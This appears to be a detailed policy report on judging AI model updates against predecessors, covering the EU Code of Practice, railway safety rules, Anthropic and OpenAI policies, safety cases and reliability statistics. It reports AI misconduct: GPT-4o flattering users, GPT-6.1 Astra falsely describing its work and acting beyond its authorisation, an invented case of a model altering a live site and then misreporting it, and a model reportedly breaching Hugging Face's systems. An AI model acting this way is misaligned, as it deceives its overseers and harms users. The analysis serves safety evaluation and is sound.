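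It is less clear how much internal testing providers must still do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template for a hypothetical developer. The August 2025 version lets the developer run "lighter-touch evaluations" on a qualifying model to confirm that it stays within established bounds, but requires full assessments for any risk where the model doesn't qualify. Samwald and colleagues don't list lighter internal testing among the specific exemptions, but they want the effort to be proportionate to the risk, and providers needn't repeat earlier assessments of a model that are still appropriate. METR warns that its template may not fully adhere to the Code, so a provider that follows it on lighter testing may not comply.

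### How does the Code compare with railway law?

The Code and the French railway guide both require an acceptable baseline and a comparison of relevant differences. They ask for very different evidence.

| Condition | French railway guide | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Operating record | At least two years in service, without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect | No minimum period, but no reasonable grounds to believe that the reference's risks are unacceptable |
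| Comparability | Comparable functions and operating conditions, with a justified claim that the list of differences is complete | No materially different risk scenario, no more than a negligible or harmless rise in scores, and no known difference that would materially increase the risk |
| Knowledge of the baseline | Thorough knowledge of its configuration, limits, operating conditions and maintenance needs | "Sufficient visibility", which the Code assumes for the provider's own models |
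| Progress in the state of the art | The applicant closes or justifies every gap between the old rules and the current ones | Benchmarks must be at least state of the art, but Appendix 2 doesn't require a review of the reference against newer safety practice |
| Independent acceptance | An independent assessor evaluates the demonstration, and the authorities approve it | The provider makes the decision and justifies it in the Model Report, which the AI Office receives |

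The Code and the railway guide differ most clearly on operating record. Opus 5 was on the market for 60 days before Opus 5.5, far short of the railway guide's two years, but it could still serve as a reference under the Code if it met the other conditions.

One argument for a shorter period in AI is that millions of people can use a model within weeks, so common faults may appear much sooner than on a single tram line. But heavy use is weaker evidence about rare or slow harms. Attackers may need months to find a way around a safeguard, and someone who used a model to plan a biological attack might not act until long after the model had been replaced.

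The Code makes some allowance for progress outside Appendix 2. If better test methods become available, or new evidence suggests that an assessment was materially inaccurate, the provider may have to update the Model Report. However, this duty concerns whether the old assessment still holds, while the one in the railway guide concerns whether the reference meets newer safety standards.

The AI Office also doesn't have to approve the comparison before release. The provider normally submits the Model Report by the time the model reaches the market. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable, but it can leave out the detailed justification for using Appendix 2. The AI Office might therefore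 not see the whole comparison until three weeks after release, when the provider may be about to launch its next model.

### Two hypothetical updates

The models and test results in this example are invented. A provider has a model that has passed the full assessment and caused no known incidents, and the AI Office has its Model Report. The provider is considering a small retune of this model and, separately, a new model that is much better at writing code.

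#### A small retune

The retune makes answers shorter and reduces needless refusals of chemistry homework. It is probably not a new model legally. METR quotes Commission guidelines that treat everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the long first stage of training) as part of the same model's lifecycle. The provider therefore first checks whether the change materially undermines the reasons in its existing Model Report. If it doesn't, the provider needs no fresh assessment, and Appendix 2 does not apply.

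If the provider decides that the change in refusals is material, it must complete a full assessment before releasing the retuned version. The provider can probably use the current version as the reference, because the Code's glossary treats such comparisons as being between single versions.

The provider foresees no new kinds of harm. On a cyber benchmark of 200 questions, the score rises from 38% to 39%, a difference of two questions. But with so few questions, the true rise could be as much as about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. The provider repeats the comparison with 5,000 questions and finds equal scores, with an uncertainty of about 2 points either way. It now has a much better reason to call any difference negligible, although it must still explain why a 2-point difference wouldn't matter.

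The biology and chemistry benchmarks also show no increase in capability. But when the provider sends both versions 1,000 requests for help with chemical weapons, the old version complies with 4 and the new one with 20. The retune reduced refusals of dangerous requests as well as harmless ones. This is a known difference that could materially increase the risk, so the new version doesn't qualify for the exemption from external evaluation for chemical and biological weapons. The provider can restore the refusals and test again, or arrange external evaluation for this risk and keep the exemption for the others.

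#### A model with much better coding ability

The coding model comes from a new pre-training run, so the provider must assess it as a new model. It refuses dangerous requests as often as the old one, but its score on the cyber benchmark rises from 38% to 61%, which the provider can't plausibly call minor. The model can also carry out long attacks that its predecessor would have abandoned halfway, which adds a new risk scenario.

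Better coding may also affect the risk of loss of control. Samwald and colleagues list automated AI research, long-term planning and autonomous operation among the capabilities that can create systemic risk, and a model that can build and run software for days without help is likely to be stronger in all three.

| Systemic risk | Small retune | Much better coding ability |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Qualifies only if the provider restores the refusals | Uncertain, because the model may be better at operating scientific software |
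| Loss of control | Qualifies if tests show no relevant change | Probably doesn't qualify |
| Cyberattacks | Qualifies if the remaining uncertainty is negligible | Doesn't qualify |
| Harmful manipulation | Qualifies if tests show no relevant change | May qualify if persuasion and related abilities are unchanged |

The provider may still release the coding model if it shows through the ordinary assessment that the model's risks are acceptable, using external evaluators for at least cyberattacks and probably loss of control. Stronger safeguards could help show this, but they wouldn't offset a large rise in the benchmark scores under Appendix 2.

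Developers usually release a new flagship model because it can do more than the last one, so Appendix 2 will rarely cover all the risks of such a release. The appendix is more useful for small retunes, cheaper models with familiar abilities, and individual risks that an update leaves unchanged.

### Guidance and published use

The experts who led the drafting asked the AI Office to issue continuing guidance as the technology develops. The Code's signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The guidance or the taskforce could settle what counts as a negligible rise in a score, or whether a similarly safe model can become a reference.

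A limited search found no Commission guidance on Appendix 2 and no provider publicly describing its use of the exemption. The search didn't cover providers' safety frameworks, their model reports or Commission enforcement, so it can't show that nobody has used the exemption. A provider could also have used it without the public knowing, because the justification goes to the AI Office and the provider doesn't have to publish a summary for a qualifying model.

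The European Commission has committed the AI Office to reviewing the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027.

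## What do AI developers compare when they release an update?

AI developers also have their own safety policies, which determine how closely they examine a new model. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the level of scrutiny depends mostly on the model's capability, or what it can do. But two of OpenAI's updates went wrong because of propensity, or what a model tends to do. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and encourage impulsive decisions, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before release because the model overstepped its authority in tests and gave inaccurate accounts of its work.

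### Anthropic's triggers for a new assessment

In October 2024, Anthropic set two triggers for a comprehensive assessment. The first was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling both gives a fourfold increase. The second was six months of accumulated improvements from post-training (the training that follows the long first stage).

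The testing interval was previously three months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. At its recent pace, Anthropic would have roughly eight launches in six months.

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, replaces these numbers with a judgement. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly available models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment, and automated research and development.

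When Anthropic releases a smaller update, it publishes a system card describing the model's tests and safeguards, then covers the model in its next Risk Report. It can analyse similar models as a group there if it justifies the grouping. Each report covers the models available on a date up to 30 days before publication, so an update released just after that date might not appear in a report for about seven months.

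The baseline for "significantly more capable" includes any model whose risks Anthropic has analysed in a system card. If every system card contains such an analysis, the baseline rises with every release. A series of modest improvements might then never trigger a separate analysis, and only the regular Risk Report would cover their total effect.

Anthropic uses a different trigger for models that only its own staff use. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed. Unlike the trigger for public releases, this one would cover a model that was no more capable than the last one but much more deceptive. For a public release, the system card or the next Risk Report could still reveal such a change.

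#### Claude Opus 4.6

Developers can compare a model with a capability threshold to decide how much work a release requires. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its policy at the time required a detailed case about misalignment once a model crossed a threshold for AI research ability. In its record of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) said it had judged that Opus 4.6 didn't cross the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

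Anthropic had anticipated this difficulty. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised to report on the risk of sabotage for every later flagship model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, five days after releasing the model.

The comparison with Opus 4.5 established only that Anthropic had to write a report. The report itself had to provide the evidence that the risk was acceptable. Because the promise names a particular model, the baseline does not change when newer models come out, which avoids the problem with "significantly more capable".

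#### Safeguards and marginal risk

To guard against chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. It promises to keep them at least as robust as the first version it introduced. If each new version were slightly weaker than the last, Anthropic would eventually break this promise, even if no single change looked important.

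The policy also has a special procedure for arguments from marginal risk, which Anthropic defines as comparisons with other AI systems that pose risks anyway. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether to go ahead. If such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the Risk Report. A comparison with Anthropic's own previous model doesn't appear to need this additional approval.

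Every Risk Report must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. It could therefore support the first premise of a comparison argument for later updates, which is that the baseline was acceptable.

### OpenAI's thresholds

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets fixed thresholds for dangerous capabilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

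Some of the thresholds compare the model with a baseline from a past year. A model reaches High for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches High for AI research if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

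A fixed date prevents the standard from drifting upwards with each model. In a hypothetical example, a novice has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous procedure with the tools of 2021, and three successive models raise that chance to 4%, 7% and 10%. Each model adds only three percentage points, but the third makes success ten times as likely as it was in 2021.

OpenAI also recognised in 2025 that it was releasing models more often. It proposed "scalable" evaluations that staff can run at the pace of releases, with occasional deeper studies to check that the quick tests are still accurate. This is sensible, but every release between two deep studies depends on the quick tests. If a deep study finds that a quick test has been missing a danger, OpenAI has to reconsider all the releases that relied on it.

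OpenAI has since changed its approach. In May 2026, it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet the EU Code and Californian law, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). The title refers to a July incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

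OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review at each of three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and public release. A model must pass the review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

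### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ten days after publishing it, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that caused a much more ordinary kind of harm.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. To make an update, engineers first train a model on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The engineers test many small changes separately and combine the successful ones into a single candidate for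 release.

The April candidate combined changes to the use of feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and the freshness of its data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). French railway rules address a similar problem by requiring an applicant to assess the whole system as well as its parts.

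#### What the tests found

OpenAI had several kinds of checks in place, and most of the results were encouraging.

| Check | What it covered | What happened in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI's account mentions no failure |
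| Expert testers | Long conversations with the model before launch | Some testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | These users seemed to like the new version |
| Sycophancy test | None existed for releases | No result |

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the expert testers didn't explicitly flag it. Company researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

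The A/B test compared the two versions directly, but it was poorly suited to detecting this problem because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings as the new reward signal. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and this change then shows up as an improvement in the A/B test.

One OpenAI update had good scores, but a few experts had doubts about it that they couldn't quantify. OpenAI launched the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

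OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy by comparing the update with the previous version, which it still had. Its staff could have sent both versions several hundred messages in which a user proposes a rash decision, and counted how often each version encouraged it. This test would not have required them to know how much sycophancy is acceptable in absolute terms. But OpenAI had not put sycophancy on its list of hazards to test before a release.

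#### Withdrawal and changes

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the effect quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident.

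Keeping the predecessor available helped OpenAI limit the damage, because it could return to a version whose behaviour it already knew. Reverting works well for harm that appears quickly and stops when the model is withdrawn, but it is much less useful if a user has already acted on bad advice.

The incident also illustrates the third premise of the comparison argument, that the use and the standard of acceptance have not changed. OpenAI found that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. A new version exactly as sycophantic as the 2024 version could have done more harm, because more people would have relied on it for decisions about their lives.

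OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to give more weight to what expert testers noticed. It would also treat deception, unreliability, hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress. It also promised to publish the known limitations of small updates, as it had previously done only for major launches.

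### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, OpenAI did block a launch over its model's behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October 2026 to succeed GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. It was meant to do more complex work without human help in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the release, according to *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, a Reuters report in The Business Times.

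Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness", a tendency to put in less effort when a task gets difficult, but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and authorisation, or for telling users what work it had done.

The details of the comparison with GPT-6 Astra come from the *Wall Street Journal*, which first reported the decision. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the newspaper's summary of an interview with Jain, who described two regressions. The new model was more deceptive, in that it wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

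For example, a user might ask a model to find out why a website is slow. A model that stays within the request would report the cause and propose a fix. One with the problems Jain described might change the live site's settings without asking, then tell the user it had only inspected them. This example is invented because OpenAI hasn't been quoted describing the tasks in its tests.

The public evidence varies in strength from one claim to the next.

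| Claim about GPT-6.1 Astra | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| OpenAI held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards | OpenAI's own post of November 2026 |
| The model fell short on scope, authorisation and communication with users | Direct quotation of Jain in the press |
| It was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and worse at respecting its authorisation | The *Wall Street Journal*'s summary of its interview with Jain |
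| How much worse it was, and on how many tasks | No figures in these accounts |

Without the figures, an outsider can't tell whether the regression was large or whether OpenAI blocked the release over a small one.

#### A regression or a missed standard?

The two kinds of statement about GPT-6.1 Astra compare it with different things. Jain's "bar" is an absolute standard, so missing it means R(N) is greater than T in the notation used earlier. A regression is a change from the predecessor and means R(N) is greater than R(B).

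Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised steps in 3 of every 1,000 tasks and its successor did so in 5. The successor fails the comparison with its predecessor whatever the absolute limit is. It would meet a limit of 6 per 1,000 but not a limit of 4. If the limit were 2, both models would exceed it, and OpenAI would also have to reconsider the model it had already released.

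OpenAI hasn't said in these accounts whether GPT-6 Astra would have passed the standard that stopped its successor. The company had been strengthening its alignment requirements since the July incident, so the standard may have risen between the two decisions.

The predecessor may also be a poor baseline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. A successor that only matched GPT-6 Astra would have had the same weakness.

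#### The next candidate

OpenAI plans to look for the root cause of the problems and train the model further, rewarding correct behaviour. It will use the same base model in future versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

A rejected model can't replace the last accepted one as the baseline, so the next candidate still has to be compared with GPT-6 Astra. Astra took 3 unauthorised steps per 1,000 tasks. If the shelved model took 5 and the next candidate takes 4, the candidate is better than the shelved model but still worse than Astra, because the developer has fixed only half of the regression.

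OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that comparisons can stop a bad update when a developer tests for the right hazard and lets the result block a launch. In April 2025, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave favourable user ratings more weight than its experts' doubts. In September 2026, it had tests for deception and unauthorised action, and the results outweighed an improvement in persistence. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Jain describes safety and alignment as involving "a trade-off".

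### From test scores to a safety argument

These policies and incidents include many comparisons between models, but few complete arguments that an update is safe because it is no worse than its predecessor. Anthropic compares capabilities to decide when it must publish a new analysis. OpenAI compared user ratings to decide whether people liked an update. Even when Anthropic compared Fable 5.2's safeguards with those of Fable 5.1, it made a separate claim about absolute risk. Neither company's policy treats matching the predecessor as sufficient proof that a model is safe.

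A table that lists a new model's scores beside its predecessor's is evidence for the second premise, that the new model is no worse. The developer still has to explain why that evidence is enough. Consider an invented release document with these results:

| Measure | Predecessor | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| False reports about its own work, per 1,000 tasks | 5 | 5 |
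| Unauthorised actions, per 1,000 tasks | 4 | 6 |

The developer might describe the update as "comparable to or better than" its predecessor on most measures. This would be true, but a reviewer couldn't yet accept it as an argument for release. The developer would need to add:

- why 4 unauthorised actions and 5 false reports per 1,000 tasks were acceptable in the predecessor;
- whether an increase of 2 unauthorised actions is within a margin that the developer fixed before the test;
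- why these three measures cover the important hazards, when none of them would detect sycophancy;
- whether people will use the update for the same tasks, with the same access to files and tools.

The answers could change the decision. Suppose the predecessor handled a million tasks a month and took about 4,000 unauthorised actions. If the update is more persistent and people give it two million tasks a month, it will take about 12,000, three times as many, even though the rate in the table rises by only half.

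## How much of the old evidence carries over to the new model?

A developer that updates a model already has evidence about the old one, such as test results, expert reviews and records of use. Some of this evidence still applies after the update and some doesn't. Engineers separate the two with change impact analysis, which has three steps:

1. List everything that has changed in the system, its use and its surroundings.
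2. Trace each claim in the old safety case to its evidence, and the evidence to the parts of the system on which it depends.
3. Mark each claim as still valid, to be retested, or void.

A claim marked for retesting still applies to the new system, but someone has to repeat the test. A void claim no longer applies, so the developer has to rewrite it and find new evidence.

Researchers have automated parts of this work for conventional software. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes a method by Kokaly and colleagues that uses a model of the system to mark parts of the safety case as "reuse", "recheck" or "revise". Another method, by Annable and colleagues, follows recorded links between the system and the safety case, but a person still has to spend time removing false alarms. If a method misses an effect of a change, a false claim can remain in the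 safety case.

Tracing is possible only if the case's writers recorded what each claim depends on. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes building each claim from a specific element of the hazard analysis, such as a possible loss, an unsafe action or a safeguard. If a change or an incident invalidates an assumption in the analysis, the developer can directly identify the claims that depend on it.

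### An example: retraining and a new tool

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer pays a red team, testers who play attackers, to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and records how long they take. The developer then calculates the risk from these times and an estimate of how long real novices would persist.

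Suppose the developer now changes the assistant's post-training to make it more persistent and gives it a web browser that can fill in forms and place orders. The table adapts six claims from the safety case. The update and some of the evidence are invented.

| Claim in the old safety case | Evidence | Effect of the update | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banned user needs a lot of time to open a new account | A separate team tried to get round the identity checks | None, because the identity checks are the same | Still valid |
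| The assistant can cause large-scale harm only by advising novices | Experts analysed the possible routes to harm | With a browser, the assistant can also take harmful steps itself | Void |
| The test requests represent what novices would ask for | Experts wrote and reviewed the requests | The requests ask for advice, but none asks for an action on the web | Void |
| Getting round the safeguards takes a novice many hours | The developer timed each member of the red team | Retraining may have changed what the assistant refuses | Retest |
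| The assistant behaves in tests as it does in real use | Staff compared test conversations with real ones | Retraining may have changed this | Retest |
| The total risk is below the developer's limit | The developer calculated it from the other results | The inputs to the calculation have changed | Retest |

Only the claim about banned users carries over unchanged. Clymer and colleagues note that a developer needs to test a given set of identity checks only once. Some claims about the developer's staff might also carry over, such as the claim that they can correct a dangerous deployment within a month. The developer would need to recheck that claim if the browser allowed harm to develop faster.

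The developer has to deal with the void claims first because the retests depend on them. If the red team started with the old requests, it would measure how hard it is to get dangerous advice but learn nothing about dangerous orders. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) suggests ranking the evidence that needs renewal according to its cost and its importance for safety. Software can repeat the cheap checks, while people handle the complex or high-stakes ones.

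Retraining and new tools tend to undermine different kinds of evidence. Lee and colleagues distinguish between limits imposed from outside a model, such as a blocked network connection, and limits in its trained behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests. Retraining puts all the evidence about behaviour in doubt but leaves the network block in place, although a more capable model may be better at finding a way round it. Adding a browser removes the block, even if the model is unchanged.

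### Why is the list of changes harder to complete for a neural network?

Modular software consists of parts that exchange data through defined interfaces. If engineers change the part that prints invoices, they can compare the old and new code line by line, find the other parts that use it, and leave the rest alone.

Old evidence doesn't always carry over. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that a more reliable component can make a system less reliable if its specification misdescribes what the system needs. Changed surroundings can also invalidate old evidence about an unchanged component. The paper's example is the Ariane 5 rocket, whose designers reused the inertial platform, a device that tracks the rocket's motion, from Ariane 4. They wrongly believed that the new rocket would be no harder on the platform,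 and its first flight failed in 1996.

A neural network has no comparable boundaries between its behaviours. It uses many of the same parameters to write code, refuse a request and report on its own work, and training adjusts those parameters. A developer can list every parameter that changed, but nobody can tell from those billions of numbers which behaviours changed. French railway rules require an applicant to justify its claim that it has listed every difference. The developer of a retrained model can do this for the changes it made to training, such as new data or a new reward signal, but not for their effects on behaviour.

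The flattery by OpenAI's GPT-4o and the dishonesty of its GPT-6.1 Astra were effects of this kind, and a list of the intended changes would not have included either of them.

Neither case was a controlled experiment. They show that serious side effects can persist until a model is ready for release, or even after release, but not how often this happens or which kinds of training cause it. To find out, a developer could train two models from the same starting point, make a single change to the training of one, and compare them on hazards the change wasn't meant to affect.

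Until a developer has such evidence, it should mark every claim about a model's behaviour for retesting after it retrains the model, including claims that seem unrelated to the change. The old test results then don't carry over, but the developer can still save a lot of work by reusing its test requests, scoring rules and analysis of threats.

Some engineers would consider this too strict. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, is stricter still, because it accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, have some sympathy with the engineers' objection. They argue that a small change can radically reduce reliability but rarely does, so the old evidence is still relevant, only less so. It is hard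 to work out how much less. They are writing about conventional engineering, and an AI developer who wanted to use the same argument would first have to show from its own updates that large side effects are rare.

Companies that build products on another firm's model face a further difficulty because, as Lee and colleagues note, the model's owner may change it without notice. If that happens, a hospital that uses the model to summarise patients' records can't complete even the first step of the analysis. The hospital can ask the owner for a fixed version, or repeat its own tests whenever the version changes.

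### Dynamic safety cases

A developer that releases a model every few weeks could easily lose track of which evidence belongs to which version. A dynamic safety case is one that people keep up to date with the help of software. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) credits the idea to Denney and colleagues. Cârlan and colleagues proposed a version for advanced AI in 2024.

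According to Lee and colleagues, the 2024 proposal links the claims in a safety case to the current state of the AI system and to live measurements, called safety performance indicators. Software can then help revise the case. One indicator might be the share of dangerous requests that get past the safeguards each week, with a limit of 1 in 10,000.

For the assistant in the table, the developer might record that the claim about bypassing the safeguards depends on the model version, the safeguards and the set of test requests. When an engineer registers a new model version, the software flags this claim for retesting, and also flags the claim about total risk that depends on it. If the developer only changes the supplier of its identity checks, the software flags the claims about banned users and total risk, and the red team's other results remain valid.

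The developer needs a separate argument for the indicators. *A Subjective Logic-based method* describes a three-part argument that the developer has chosen enough indicators, collects and analyses every breach of a limit, and responds to the breaches. The paper also describes work by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, who ask what could prove each claim wrong while the system is running, then decide which observation would trigger a review.

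Finding a jailbreak for sale would be such an observation. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that defeats the safeguards. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the red team keeps looking for jailbreaks on black markets and social media after release. The developer uses the team's findings to recalculate the risk and tries to strengthen the safeguards before the risk reaches the limit.

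There is little evidence yet on how well dynamic safety cases work for AI. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their proposal on a template for a cybersecurity case, and a limited search found no later test on a series of real model releases. Lee and colleagues found that at most a tenth of the studies they reviewed connect safety claims to monitoring during use.

Software can also only follow the links people have recorded. A dynamic safety case for GPT-4o could have prompted OpenAI to repeat all its existing tests in April 2025, but it would not have prompted a test for sycophancy unless someone had already written a claim about it. The method is therefore most useful for making sure a busy developer doesn't forget the hazards it already knows about.

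### Can the new model inherit its predecessor's track record?

The old model may also have handled millions of tasks with few failures. If the new model is an improvement, a developer might credit it with at least the same reliability. Littlewood and colleagues examine this reasoning mathematically for conventional software, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. They measure reliability as the probability that the system fails on a random demand. The new system has to meet the same requirements in the same environment as the old one.

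Littlewood and colleagues use Bayesian statistics. An assessor begins with a prior distribution, which sets out the possible failure probabilities and how likely each one is, and updates it as test results come in. The assessor knows little about the new system, so one option is to start with the distribution for the old one. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this can be too optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse.

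Suppose, for example, that the old system either never fails or fails on one demand in ten, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. If the old system never fails, neither does the new one. If the old system fails on one demand in ten, the new one fails on one in a hundred. The new system is therefore no worse in either case.

The assessor runs the new system *n* times without a failure. A perfect system always passes, while a system with failure probability *q* passes all *n* runs with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Since the two possibilities began equally likely, the expected failure probability after the test is

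*q*(1 − *q*)ⁿ / (1 + (1 − *q*)ⁿ).

With the old system's distribution, *q* is 0.1, so after 50 runs (1 − *q*)ⁿ is about 0.005 and the formula gives an expected failure probability of about 0.0005. With the correct distribution for the new system, *q* is 0.01, (1 − *q*)ⁿ is about 0.605, and the formula gives about 0.0038. The assessor who used the old distribution has therefore underestimated the expected failure probability by a factor of more than seven.

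| Failure-free runs of the new system | Expected failure probability with the old system's distribution | Expected failure probability with the new system's distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0050 |
| 20 | 0.0108 | 0.0045 |
| 30 | 0.0041 | 0.0043 |
| 50 | 0.0005 | 0.0038 |

The old distribution is cautious before any tests but becomes optimistic at the thirtieth run. Fifty clean runs almost rule out a system that fails one time in ten, but a system that fails one time in a hundred would pass all 50 about 61% of the time. The assessor who borrowed the old distribution never considered a failure rate of one in a hundred, so the clean runs seem to prove that the system is perfect. The engineers' improvement has made the remaining fault harder to find, so the assessor needs more tests to rule it out.

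The effect also appears with less extreme numbers. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor has a continuous distribution for the old system's failure probability, with a mean of about 0.001, and is certain that the new system is no worse. After 100,000 failure-free runs, their cautious estimate of the new system's failure probability is 0.000026. Using the old system's distribution for the new one would give about 0.000009, roughly a third of that.

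#### When the assessor isn't certain

In practice, an assessor can rarely be certain that a new system is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues therefore calculate the highest expected failure probability consistent with the assessor's beliefs. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. Before any tests, the new system's expected failure probability could be as high as about 0.11. Most of this comes from the 10% chance that the new system is worse, because the assessor's beliefs don't rule out that it would then fail on every demand.

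Testing the new system greatly lowers the worst-case figure, to 0.00104 after 1,000 failure-free runs. But further runs can't bring it below 0.001, the failure probability that the assessor was willing to claim for the old system. To get a lower figure, the assessor has to say more about how good the old system might be, for example by giving a probability that it has no faults.

The assessor also needs a basis for the 90%. Salako and colleagues discuss several, including the repair of known faults, better development methods and an added safety monitor. None of them justifies certainty. Repairs sometimes introduce new faults, and a better method can occasionally produce a worse product. Salako and colleagues recommend looking at how often similar changes have made things worse. If an AI developer found that 3 of its last 20 updates had made some hazard worse, it could hardly claim to be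 99% sure that the next one would not. The true number might be higher than 3, because the developer can only count the regressions it noticed.

A longer track record can even weaken the case for the new system. Salako and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that has driven without a fatality in one city and will move to another, where the company believes conditions are at least as favourable. The company wants to be 95% confident that the car will cause no more than one fatal accident per 100 million miles in the new city. More fatality-free miles in the old city raise this confidence at first, but in their calculations the benefit peaks at about 500 million miles and then declines.

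This happens because the company is only 95% sure that the car will do as well in the new city. An extremely long record shows that the car is superb in the old city, but doesn't rule out that it is mediocre in the new one. The method assumes the worst that the company's stated beliefs allow, so it gives this possibility more weight as the record grows. The company could avoid the problem if it had evidence that a large drop in safety between the two cities was very unlikely.

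AI updates fit these calculations less well than reactor software does. They assume that demands are independent and that the tests resemble real use. But people give a new model different tasks, and attackers learn from their failures. A developer therefore can't simply convert the old model's months of use into a number of tests that the new one may skip. It can still use the old model's record to choose better tests, because it can try every past incident on the new model.

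## How can tests show that the new model is no worse?

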